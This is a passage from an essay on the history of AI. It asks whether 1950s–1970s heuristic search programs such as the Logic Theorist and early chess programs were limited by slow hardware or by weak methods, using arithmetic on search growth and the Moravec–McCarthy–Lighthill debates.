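# Was Early AI Limited by Computing Power or by Ideas? Heuristic Search from the 1950s to 2026

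## What is heuristic search, and what does a faster computer do for it?

Heuristic search solves problems by trying sequences of steps, using rules of thumb to choose which steps to try. It was the main technique in artificial intelligence from the mid-1950s into the 1970s, when researchers used it to prove theorems, play chess and checkers, and solve puzzles. The programs solved easy cases but ran out of time or memory on harder ones, and people still disagree about why. One view is that the computers, up to millions of times slower than today's, were too slow and had too little memory. Another is that the methods were wrong and would have failed on any computer. A third is that the programs lacked knowledge of the subjects they worked on. Judging between these views requires understanding how the work of a search grows and how little a faster computer can offset that growth.

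### States, operators and trees

A search begins with a state, which is a description of a situation, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the formulas a program has proved so far. Operators are the permitted steps that turn one state into another, such as legal moves or rules of inference. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a problem as a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates for the test. Their Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic, had worked this way since the mid-1950s. Being able to recognise a solution doesn't give a program a way to generate one directly, so it has to try candidates. Any beginner can recognise checkmate, for example, but nobody has a procedure that goes straight from the opening position to a forced win.

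The possibilities form a tree in which each point is a state and each line leading away from it is an operator. The branching factor, b, is the average number of choices open at each step. In an example from the Computer History Museum, a mechanical mouse in a maze can go left, right or straight on at every crossing, so b is 3. Ten crossings give 3^10 = 59,049 routes, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. In general, a tree has b^d end points at depth d. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had disappointed, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion.

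Researchers knew about the difficulty before Lighthill. Marvin Minsky's 1960 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, put the number of paths through checkers at about 10^40 and through chess at about 10^120. Minsky imagined every particle in the galaxy as a computer, all working in parallel at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, and concluded that the chess calculation would still take impossibly long. If 10^68 particles each made 10^24 steps a second, it would take 10^28 seconds, while only about 4 × 10^17 seconds have passed since the Big Bang. But playing chess well does not require searching every path.

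### Heuristics, general methods and tricks

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers a search towards likely solutions without guaranteeing one. Minsky used the word more loosely, for any trick that makes problem-solving more efficient, and warned against treating "heuristic" as the opposite of "foolproof". Heuristics can help only where the problem has a pattern to exploit. Newell and Simon pointed out that if solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no program could do better than any other except by luck.

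Their example of a problem whose structure makes search unnecessary is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A blind program would try different numbers for X. A better one compares the equation with the form the answer must take, X = something. It subtracts CX from both sides to remove it from the right, subtracts B from both sides to remove it from the left, and divides by A − C. Each step has one sensible choice, so b is 1 and the number of paths doesn't grow.

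Means–ends analysis, as Newell and Simon called it, finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then applies an operator that reduces it. It is a general method, meaning a procedure that works across many problems without depending on facts about any one of them. Best-first search, which always continues from the state that looks closest to the goal, is also general. A bag of tricks is a collection of hand-made rules, each useful for one kind of problem, like "look at captures first" in chess. In practice, programs mix the two. For means–ends analysis, a person still has to supply the list that matches differences with operators, and the list for algebra is no use in chess. General methods were also called "weak methods" because they limit the combinatorial explosion without preventing it. A program falls back on them when it doesn't know enough to go straight to the answer.

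Occasionally one idea makes the search unnecessary. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard, a program can spend a very long time trying to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. But the two missing squares have the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so it can't be done. Newell and Simon had no explanation of how a program might come up with that argument. They suspected that finding it would also take a search, through possible ways of describing the problem rather than possible solutions.

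### Searching a game

In a game, the search must also account for an opponent's moves. Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, credits the word to Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program at IBM. An average chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and no program can follow them all to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function. This is a formula that scores a position without searching further, mostly by counting material and then adjusting for pawn structure, king safety and so on. The program then passes the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move.

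A full-width search, often called brute force, examines every legal move to a set depth. A selective search examines only the moves that chess or other domain knowledge marks as plausible. If it keeps 7 of 35 moves at every turn, a six-ply search has 117,649 end positions, compared with 1.8 billion for a full-width search. But the rule for choosing the seven will sometimes discard the move that mattered. Marsland thought this kind of pruning unreliable and advised against it. Strong human players do seem to succeed with something similar. Newell and Simon cited evidence that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches.

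Alpha–beta pruning also skips moves, but only those that cannot change the result. Suppose a program has found that move A guarantees a score of at least 5. It then turns to move B, and the first opposing reply it checks limits the score to 3. The other replies could only lower B's score, so the program skips them, and its final choice is as good as if it had checked every reply.

How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If the best move comes first everywhere, the number of end positions falls from b^d to

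b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, proved this, and the reason behind it is short. To be certain of a position's value, a program needs a plan for the player to move that secures at least that value. The plan names a single move on that player's turns but must cover every reply, so it branches only on the opponent's plies, and there are ⌊d/2⌋ of those. The program also needs a plan for the opponent that holds the score to no more than the same value, and this one branches only on the first player's plies, ⌈d/2⌉ of them. The two plans share exactly one line of play, the one both sides would choose, and counting it once gives the −1.

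Rules that take little computation can sort moves into nearly perfect order. They don't have to identify the best move every time, which would make the search unnecessary. According to *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, a section of a textbook on parallel computing, real chess programs order their moves almost perfectly.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

With b = 35, the two formulas give these numbers of end positions:

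| Depth in plies | Full search | Alpha–beta, perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.25 × 10^12 | 3,001,249 |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 3,676,531,249 |

Without pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by 35, so a computer a thousand times faster lets the program search log 1000 / log 35, or about 1.9, plies deeper in the same time. With perfect alpha–beta, each extra ply multiplies the work by √35 on average, about 5.9, and the same computer adds about 3.9 plies.

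A machine that examines s positions a second for T seconds can examine sT positions, so a full search reaches depth log(sT) / log b. Because depth grows with the logarithm of speed, doubling the speed adds about a fifth of a ply when b is 35, however fast the machine already is. Tightening the code so that each position takes half as many instructions has the same effect. Pruning reduces the number of positions from b^d to roughly 2b^(d/2), which is nearly the same as replacing 35 choices with 6, and so it roughly doubles the depth within reach at any speed. Faster hardware makes a good pruning rule more useful because it allows deeper searches, and the saving from pruning grows with depth, from about 21,000-fold at six plies to about 900 million-fold at twelve.

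Suppose that producing and scoring one position takes 1,000 instructions. A computer that runs 40,000 instructions a second, about the speed of the first machines used for AI, then handles 40 positions a second. At that rate, a full six-ply search takes nearly a year and a half, and the pruned search takes 36 minutes. On a machine a thousand times faster, the full search takes 13 hours and the pruned search takes two seconds.

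Alpha–beta only works when there is an opponent, though. A theorem prover has none, so any reduction in its branching must come from heuristics without the same guarantee.

### The machines

Newell and Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, worked on the JOHNNIAC, a one-off computer at the RAND Corporation in California. It had 5,000 vacuum tubes and cost $470,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *JOHNNIAC CPU*. An addition took 25 microseconds, including memory access, by the figures in BRL's *JOHNNIAC* (1961), part of a survey of American computers by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories. That makes 40,000 additions a second, or 0.04 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, a rough measure of computer speed). RAND had fitted a faster adder by 1961, so the machine was probably slower in 1955. Its main memory, of magnetic cores, held 4,096 words of 40 bits, about 20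 kilobytes, and a rotating drum held another 12,288 words. The machine began with only 256 words of memory and got its cores in March 1955, according to Mort Bernstein, who wrote software for it, in a timeline reproduced in Thelen's *Johnniac*.

The IBM 704, which ran Samuel's checkers program, was about as fast, taking 24 microseconds for an addition. One of its core units held 4,096 words of 36 bits, and customers who could afford more could have eight times that. By the end of the 1960s, many AI laboratories had a Digital Equipment Corporation PDP-10.

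| Machine | Approximate speed | Main memory |
|---|---|---|
| JOHNNIAC (cores from 1955) | 0.04 MIPS | 20 kilobytes |
| IBM 704 (mid-1950s) | 0.04 MIPS | 18 to 147 kilobytes |
| PDP-10 (first model, late 1960s) | 0.4 MIPS | up to 1.2 megabytes |
| Laptop (2026) | 10,000 MIPS per core, perhaps 100,000 in all | 16 gigabytes |

The laptop figures are rough estimates, but the ratios are large enough that even a sizable error would matter little. The laptop is somewhere between a few hundred thousand and a few million times as fast as the JOHNNIAC and has about 800,000 times the memory. Reliability mattered too. In the second half of 1956, the JOHNNIAC ran for an average of ten hours between errors, enough time for about 1.4 billion additions, which one laptop core can do in well under a second.

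### Running out of room

A faster chip doesn't help a search that is limited by memory, because it only fills the memory sooner. How quickly memory fills depends on the kind of search. Depth-first search follows one line to the end, backs up and tries the next, so it stores only the current line and the untried moves along it. For six plies of chess, that is a couple of hundred entries. Best-first search has to keep every state it might return to, and the number of those states grows as fast as the tree does.

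Suppose a chess position takes ten words of memory. The JOHNNIAC's entire core memory could then hold about 400 positions, with no space left for the program, and two full plies require 1,225. At 40 positions a second, the memory would fill in ten seconds. A PDP-10 with all the memory it could address could not store three full plies. The laptop can store five but not six. The depth a computer can store grows with the logarithm of its memory, just as the depth it can search grows with the logarithm of its speed, so 800,000 times as much memory adds a little under four plies.

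Small memories led researchers to favour particular methods. Chess programs used depth-first search to save memory, as Newell and Simon noted, although best-first search had existed in rudimentary form since the Logic Theorist. A program that ran out of core memory on the JOHNNIAC could use the drum, but reaching a word there took 1,000 microseconds on average, compared with 15 in core, so running short of memory slowed the program down.

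Memory also affected pruning. Marsland described how programs on small machines generated moves one at a time to save space, which left them little chance to sort the moves first, and alpha–beta prunes much less when moves are poorly sorted. A program with enough memory can also store positions it has already analysed and recognise them when a different order of moves leads back to them. Knowledge takes up memory too. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level chess might need about 50,000 stored patterns. Even at one word each, these would have taken three times the capacity of the JOHNNIAC's cores and drum combined, so some programs may have lacked knowledge partly because the machine had no room for it.

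### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs mostly didn't run on faster machines. In the book chapter *Power and Presence*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) plotted the computers that AI researchers used and found them stuck near 1 MIPS for the whole period. He attributes this to the field buying cheaper computers as prices fell, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations at the end of that decade. Researchers had many more machines, but each was about as fast as the last. Speed rose only when prices stopped falling, reaching 10 MIPS on a personal computer in 1993 and over 100 in 1997. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, contrasts this with nuclear weapons laboratories, which kept buying new supercomputers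 over the same years.

The figure of "about 1 MIPS" is approximate. By Moravec's own doubling times, a dollar bought roughly ten thousand times more computing in 1989 than in 1965, while the prices he lists fell a thousandfold, so the machines' power could have risen tenfold. The 1950s machines were also well below 1 MIPS. Still, a tenfold rise in a quarter of a century is very little growth for computing, and it adds only two-thirds of a ply to a full-width chess search. Chess was the big exception, because computer companies and designers of special machines took an interest in it. Moravec estimated that the number of move sequences chess machines could explore grew ten-million-fold over forty years. By the arithmetic above, that adds 4.5 plies without pruning and 9 with it.

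It is less clear what the plateau proves. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether, if speed set the pace, it was the speed of the typical researcher's machine or of the best one. If it was the typical one, the field could have moved faster by sacking most of its staff and buying the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered that AI never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that some researchers, including John McCarthy, didn't believe they needed one. Taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the remaining 1% would have gained a factor of 100, which he reckoned was about seven years' progress in hardware. In 1992 he had run his own robot program on a Connection Machine, a supercomputer with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation.

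Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. Moravec's evidence that AI advances with hardware came from chess and from recognising images, speech and handwriting, and many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need more computing power than was available. They chose problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster machines might not have helped much. Moravec replied that human intuition needs both vast computation and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, which concedes a fair part of Hanson's point. The plateau shows that most AI programs never got the faster machines, but it can't show how well they would have done with them.

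The direct way to find out is a time-leap comparison, which runs old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Chess suits this well because it has a common scale of playing strength, the Elo rating, on which a 200-point lead means scoring about 76%. When a new program does well on an old computer, the old computer had a hardware overhang, meaning it could have done much more if anyone had known better algorithms. The six-ply search above is a small example. On a machine running 40,000 instructions a second, it would have taken nearly a year and a half without alpha–beta but could have taken 36 minutes with it.

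## Who blamed slow computers for early AI's failures, and who disagreed?

In May 1976, Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote an essay arguing that the laboratory's computers were about a million times too slow to match a human brain, and that this was a main reason AI had disappointed. John McCarthy, who ran the laboratory, thought the field was short of ideas, and he wrote a reply the same month. By then Lighthill had told Britain's science funders that the combinatorial explosion cancelled out any gains from faster computers, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that digital computers, however fast, were unsuited to much of the job.

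### How far short the machines fell

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, based his estimate on eyesight because biologists had worked out some of what the neurons near the retina do. These neurons carry out simple operations on each part of an image, such as picking out edges or subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings. Moravec estimated how many of these operations the human visual system performs per second and how many a PDP-10 could perform.

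The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which he treated as a picture of a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that it applies a thousand operations to every picture. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-pixel picture.

On a PDP-10, one such operation on a picture of 256 × 256 pixels took at least 10 seconds, even in tight hand-written code. A picture that size has a sixteenth of a million pixels, so a full million would take 160 seconds, and the machine managed 1/160 of an operation a second. The ratio is

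10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000.

He then conceded that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He cut his estimate by a factor of about ten for this, which put the human visual system at "a mere 100,000 PDP-10 equivalents".

The estimate for the computer in this calculation is reasonably sound. Ten seconds for 65,536 pixels is about 150 microseconds a pixel, or 60 instructions at 0.4 MIPS, and a threefold error there would hardly matter. The estimate for the brain is much weaker, because nobody knew whether the deeper layers of the cortex do the same sort of work as the retina, or whether a seeing machine would need all thousand operations.

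Moravec made a second estimate by counting how many bits of new information each system could generate in a second. He got 8.5 million for the PDP-10 and 40 trillion for a brain of 40 billion neurons that can each switch once a millisecond. He called the ratio about a million, though those figures give 4.7 million. The two estimates roughly agree, but both measure how active the hardware could be, not how much of that activity a particular task requires.

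But in the essay Moravec attributed much of the gap to the PDP-10 being a general-purpose machine. He reckoned that its components, rewired for a single task, could generate about a trillion bits a second, within a factor of 40 of his figure for the brain. Nobody could build a new machine for every experiment, though. Ordinary users also had to share the PDP-10, which cut the power available to each by a factor of ten, and programming in a high-level language cut it by another ten. Running under an interpreter could leave them with 10,000 bits a second, about a thousandth of what the machine could do as built.

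Moravec expected the gap to close by about 1986. A thousand dollars already bought a small computer not much weaker than a PDP-10, and he thought prices would fall a thousandfold in ten years, so a million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s. That is roughly 400,000 MIPS, or four of the 2026 laptops. By 1998, he had raised the requirement to 100 million MIPS and expected affordable machines to reach it in the 2020s, as the AI researcher Samuel Albanie (2025) recounts in *Reflections on 2025*. Given this 250-fold revision, his original figure of a million PDP-10s is best read as a guess that could be off by a factor of a hundred or more.

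### "With enough power anything will fly"

The essay's most quoted passage compares AI with aviation. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people flew, and Moravec thought that intelligent animals, including octopuses and crows, did the same for AI. He argued that an aircraft is very hard to build without enough power for its weight, but that even a shingle will fly with enough. Engineers refined their aerodynamics after they had some clumsy aeroplanes to learn from, whereas AI researchers, who lacked computing power, were trying to work out the ideal design first. With faster machines they could try several crude schemes and improve the best one. Richard Sutton revived much of this argument in 2019 as the "bitter lesson".

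Moravec's analogy is less one-sided than he made it. He used human-powered flight as an example of what happens when power is short, but in August 1977 Paul MacCready's *Gossamer Condor* won the prize for human-powered flight with one cyclist pedalling. Its huge, very light wing made up for the lack of an engine.

Moravec also claimed that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that existing machines were too slow to run them. He didn't say there what the solutions were. He kept the sentence unchanged in the less technical 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), although McCarthy had already told him it was false.

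Moravec thought few colleagues agreed with him because of wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done, fear that admitting the shortage of computing power would cost AI its funding, and snobbery, meaning the wish to discover laws of intelligence the way physicists discover laws of nature. But he also wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years while AI's results had been embarrassingly sparse, which on its face suggests that speed was not the obstacle. His later explanation, that AI researchers had taken the improvement as cheaper machines rather than faster ones, resolves this, but it isn't in the 1976 essay.

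### Five hours to cross a room

Slow computers hampered Moravec's own work on a program to steer the Stanford Cart, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, around obstacles. By his account in the 1978 version, the program needed several minutes of computing for each picture. He often couldn't tell whether a change had helped until he had processed tens of pictures, which took hours. He left some ideas untried because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100. One was to take pictures at much shorter intervals than every two feet, which needed very little new programming and which he was almost certain would help.

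Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), gives times for the finished system. The Cart moved in short lurches, and before each one the computer spent 10 to 15 minutes taking in the pictures and planning, so the Cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. An interesting course was at least 15 metres long, so a run took three to five hours, and the battery for the video system lasted five at most. Moravec could get the computer nearly to himself only between 2 and 6 a.m. on some nights and on some weekend mornings. The computer was a KL-10, a later model of the PDP-10 that ran at about 2.5 MIPS, according to Cyberneticzoo's page *1960 – Stanford Cart*. At that speed, 15 minutes of computing is a little over 2 billion instructions, which one core of a 2026 laptop can run in about a fifth of a second.

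Two long indoor runs went almost perfectly, although he had to stop one because the battery ran down. The outdoor run went worse. The Cart moved so slowly that shadows shifted by up to half a metre between lurches. The program was using the edges of those shadows as landmarks, so it lost track of the Cart's position. Later the Cart drove into a large cardboard icosahedron.

A faster computer would have dealt with the shadows, but not with every problem. The program often missed obstacles made of plain white cardboard because they had too little surface detail to track. It also misjudged the Cart's position because one step did not use the program's own prediction of how far the Cart should have moved. Moravec later decided that this could be called a trivial bug. When he added the prediction and reran the pictures from the outdoor run, nearly all the position errors disappeared.

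Some of the Cart's worst failures were programming mistakes with simple fixes that would have run on the same machine. But the complete system was ready only two weeks before the laboratory moved buildings, and each run took so long that Moravec completed only three in the final week. On a machine a thousand times faster, he could have made hundreds of runs and would probably have found the mistakes on the first day.

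### McCarthy's test

In his reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the existing computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", but granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

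These opinions are more compatible than they seem. A good enough program for the PDP-10 might exist, but people might find it sooner by experimenting on a much faster machine. McCarthy rejected the idea that researchers already had the methods and only needed faster computers.

Using Moravec's own figures, McCarthy calculated that a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, for one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the new KL-10, McCarthy put the figure at 32,000 seconds, a little under nine hours. He argued that if a brute-force solution to vision was known, Moravec could run it overnight on a single picture and show everyone the result.

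This is the best argument in the exchange. A slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one, only later, as long as the problem fits in its memory. A million pixels at the 64 grey levels Moravec used would have filled nearly two-thirds of the memory of a fully equipped PDP-10, which is tight but not hopeless. Nine hours a picture is too slow to steer a robot but would have been fine for a demonstration, and nobody produced one then or in the years that followed.

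It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that slow machines stop people from *finding* solutions, though. To compare two versions of a program, Moravec needed tens of pictures. At nine hours each, thirty pictures take 270 hours, or eleven days on a KL-10 with no other users. A researcher who needed a hundred attempts to get the program right would need three years. Moravec's best evidence, the Cart, supports this claim but offers little support for the claim about known solutions.

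### Does the explosion cancel faster computers?

Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, wrote his report after two months of reading and talking to researchers, and the Science Research Council published it in 1973. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) treated the combinatorial explosion as a general obstacle, and said that in theorem proving it was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He argued that programs did well only when their programmers had put in a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem, a view that some AI researchers later promoted as the "knowledge principle". In chess, he thought the machine supplied quick and reliable look-ahead, while the intelligence lay in the evaluation function, which people had written.

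McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and Minsky's 1960 figures for checkers and chess support this. He also objected that Lighthill used "heuristic" for programs that store a lot of human knowledge about a problem, when the word normally means a device for reducing the explosion. Under Lighthill's definition, any success of heuristic search counts as a success for human knowledge, and never for general techniques such as means–ends analysis.

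McCarthy reported that chess programs usually went wrong because they had not examined a line of play, and less often because they had misjudged a final position. Newer programs often had simpler evaluation functions than older ones. These observations favour search, and therefore faster computers, although he expected master-level chess to need stored patterns. He also conceded that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving, and that every so often somebody announced a universal scheme for intelligence and published predictions that failed.

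Neither of them did the calculations. Lighthill defined the combinatorial explosion as the growth in the number of ways to group the items in a store of knowledge as the store gets larger. How serious a problem this is depends on how the work grows, and the table shows what a millionfold speed-up adds in each case.

| Task | Growth of the work | What a millionfold speed-up adds |
|---|---|---|
| One operation on a picture | number of pixels | a million times as many pixels |
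| Comparing every pair of n facts | n² | 1,000 times as many facts |
| Trying every group of five facts | n⁵ | 16 times as many facts |
| Search with 1.5 choices a step | 1.5^d | 34 more steps |
| Chess with perfect alpha–beta | about 35^(d/2) | 7.8 more plies |
| Search with 10 choices a step | 10^d | 6 more steps |
| Chess, every line, no pruning | 35^d | 3.9 more plies |
| Trying every possible set of facts | 2^n | 20 more facts |

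Lighthill was right about unguided theorem provers. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps with ten choices at each, and the computer can try a billion sequences. That is enough to try every sequence of nine steps. A computer a million times faster could try every sequence of 15 steps, but searching all 30 would still take 10^15 times as many tries.

Lighthill was wrong to treat the combinatorial explosion as a general law. Moravec's main example was vision, where the work grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so a computer twice as fast can handle twice as many. Lighthill even blamed the explosion for speech recognisers that coped only with tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. But a program identifies a spoken word by comparing it with each word it has stored, so doubling the vocabulary only doubles the work. By 1978 Moravec could cite programs that followed spoken commands from vocabularies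 of a hundred words.

The law also fails when the standard a program must meet doesn't rise. A chess program only has to see further than its opponent, and human opponents don't improve a thousandfold every couple of decades, so eight extra plies could be enough. The law weakens when a heuristic narrows the choices. Cutting them from 10 a step to 1.5 lets the same speed-up extend the search by 34 steps instead of 6, so knowledge makes faster hardware more useful.

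Lighthill's report also contains some evidence that slow computers were a limit. He noted that a large computer was only just enough for Terry Winograd's much-admired MIT program to hold a slow typed conversation about toy blocks on a table. He also listed limited computer power among the reasons why robots worked in simplified table-top worlds. But he expected the combinatorial explosion to block anything wider, so he saw no point in waiting for a bigger machine.

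### Intelligence as the avoidance of search

Newell and Simon published their Turing lecture two months before Moravec finished his essay. They used the exponential growth of search to define intelligence, arguing that a system with limited resources is intelligent to the extent that it chooses well what to do next. A large search was therefore a sign that the program didn't know enough. They warned against expecting even the biggest and fastest computers to make up for ignorance. They said theory didn't rule out good chess by brute force, but experience had made it look much less promising than it had at the start.

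They took hardware seriously. They attributed part of the human advantage in seeing and hearing to the parallel, special-purpose structure of the eye and ear, which is close to Moravec's point. They also named computing power as one of two limits on progress over the following quarter-century. The other was the number of talented young researchers entering the field, which they thought was probably more important.

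Their argument has a gap. If intelligence means searching little, a program that examines millions of positions isn't very intelligent, but it may still win. The definition doesn't predict how strongly a program will play, and the lecture's only evidence against brute-force chess was that large searches had produced modest results so far on the machines of the time.

### Dreyfus and the wrong kind of machine

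Dreyfus (1965) had made the most sweeping objection a decade earlier in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. The paper discusses a chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and thought a computer could do it. He called the noticing "zeroing in" and thought it was a different process. Since good players examine so few positions, this one can't have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders in turn. Dreyfus thought that cues from the whole board, at the edge of awareness, had drawn the player's attention to it.

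He used this to explain why AI kept having early successes and then stalling. Programs did well where counting out was feasible, and failed where only zeroing in could avoid exponential growth. He compared claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree and reports that he is on his way to the moon. He thought digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal systems, among which he included checkers. Natural language, and complex formal systems such as chess and Go, would need computers "of an entirely different sort", and the only existing prototype was the brain. In the meantime, he suggested that people and computers work together. For example, a chess player who could spot the promising area and leave the counting out to a machine would be a formidable opponent.

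Dreyfus's case against chess programs has two weak points. He argued that a program could search far enough ahead in checkers but not in chess, and that this difference of degree became a difference in kind in practice. But where the line falls depends on how fast the computer is. And even if people play by zeroing in, a program may not have to. Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Seven years later Lighthill, himself a critic of the field, put the best ones at the standard of an experienced amateur. Dreyfus's argument about language does not depend on computer speed. He held that everyday language has no complete set of rules, so even a faster computer would have nothing definite to search.

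Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), with a chapter on Dreyfus's accusation that Simon had concealed the difficulties of his chess program.

### What a much faster computer should change

If Moravec was right about known brute-force solutions, some programs from the 1960s and 1970s should become very good when run unaltered on a computer a million times faster. McCarthy's comments imply that they would improve much less, because their ideas were inadequate. His belief in what the computers of his time could do, if well programmed, also implies that a modern program should do surprisingly well on a machine from 1976, revealing a large hardware overhang.

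If Lighthill was right, a general program with little built-in knowledge would gain a few steps from faster computers and then stall again, while programs full of knowledge about their subject would keep pulling ahead. A program that won by speed, with only simple knowledge, would count against him and against Newell and Simon's expectation that the strongest programs would come from searching less. If Dreyfus was right, faster computers could play better checkers, but no digital computer working alone could play strong chess or Go. His position was the most at risk of being proved wrong, and IBM's Deep Blue refuted the chess part when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

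Moravec's weaker claim, that fast machines help people discover better methods, is harder to test. Rerunning an old program can't show what its programmers would have thought of next if a test had taken two seconds instead of five hours. The evidence has to come from the history of the ideas, including when each one appeared and whether anybody could have tried it on the machines available at the time.

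## Was the Logic Theorist held back by its computer or by its method?

There is enough evidence to test both explanations. Newell, Shaw and Simon ran the Logic Theorist on the JOHNNIAC and recorded which theorems it proved and when it gave up. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang tried a completely different method on the same theorems, using a machine of about the same speed. In 2026 two people ran versions of the original program on modern computers.

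### How the program looked for a proof

The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The early chapters deal with statements that combine letters using "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). They start from five axioms, such as (A ∨ A) → A, and define p → q as ¬p ∨ q.

The program began with the theorem it had to prove and worked backwards. It first tried substitution, which means checking whether the goal is a special case of a formula already on its list. That is enough for theorem 2.01, (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which amounts to the principle that a statement implying its own falsehood is false. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, prints the proof that a later version of the program finds, and it comes down to three lines:

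1. Axiom 1.2: (A ∨ A) → A
2. Put ¬p in place of A: (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p
3. Use the definition to rewrite ¬p ∨ ¬p as p → ¬p: (p → ¬p) → ¬p

If substitution failed, the program looked for a step that would give it an easier goal. To prove B by detachment, it found a known formula A → B and made A the new goal. To prove A → C by chaining, it found a known formula A → B and made B → C the new goal. It could also start from a known B → C and make A → B the new goal.

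The proof of theorem 2.17, (¬q → ¬p) → (p → q), uses both chaining and detachment. O'Rorke (1989) works through it in *LT Revisited*, an experiment with a rewritten version of the program. Axiom 1.4, (A ∨ B) → (B ∨ A), lets the program swap the two halves of an "or". By the definition of implication, ¬q → ¬p is ¬¬q ∨ ¬p, and swapping the halves gives ¬p ∨ ¬¬q, which is p → ¬¬q. Chaining therefore leaves the goal (p → ¬¬q) → (p → q). Axiom 1.6 is (A → B) → ((C ∨ A) → (C ∨ B)), and with the right substitutions its second half is that goal. Detachment then leaves only ¬¬q → q to prove, which is theorem 2.14 and already on the list.

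The finished proof does not show the search that produced it. At each goal the program could try every formula on its list with detachment and with both kinds of chaining, and most of the resulting goals led nowhere. The list also grew, because the program added each theorem after attempting it, even if the attempt failed. By the last of the 52 theorems, the program had 56 formulas to try at every goal, up from five.

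### Fourteen failures

Before the program ran on a computer, Newell and Simon worked through parts of it by hand, with students and family members acting as its routines. They expected it to prove the 60 or so theorems in the chapter. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), which they published with Shaw, reports that it attempted the first 52 and proved only 38. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the one in *Principia*, and Simon showed the new proof to Russell, who was delighted.

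The Logic Theorist failed to prove 14 theorems. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that it could not prove one of them and believed that it could not prove another. Most of the failed attempts ended because the program ran out of time or space. So up to a dozen of the failures might have been due to the computer's limits, but one or two certainly were not.

O'Rorke names theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, as one that the method cannot reach. The obvious proof starts from p ∨ ¬p and replaces ¬p with ¬¬¬p. To justify the replacement, the program needs the formula (p ∨ ¬p) → (p ∨ ¬¬¬p), which isn't on its list and needs a proof of its own. But each step of the Logic Theorist combines one formula from the list with one remaining goal, so the program can't prove this extra formula along the way, however fast the computer is.

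The time limit is harder to interpret. The program spent 12 minutes proving theorem 2.45 and 23 minutes failing to prove 2.31. In the late 1950s, rented IBM machines took over most of RAND's ordinary computing and the JOHNNIAC became practically free for researchers, according to the programming-language history site hopl.info. The machine was reliable enough to run for several hours, though doing so was risky, so the programmers at least partly chose to stop after 23 minutes. They had less choice about the JOHNNIAC's small memory.

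### Wang's three minutes

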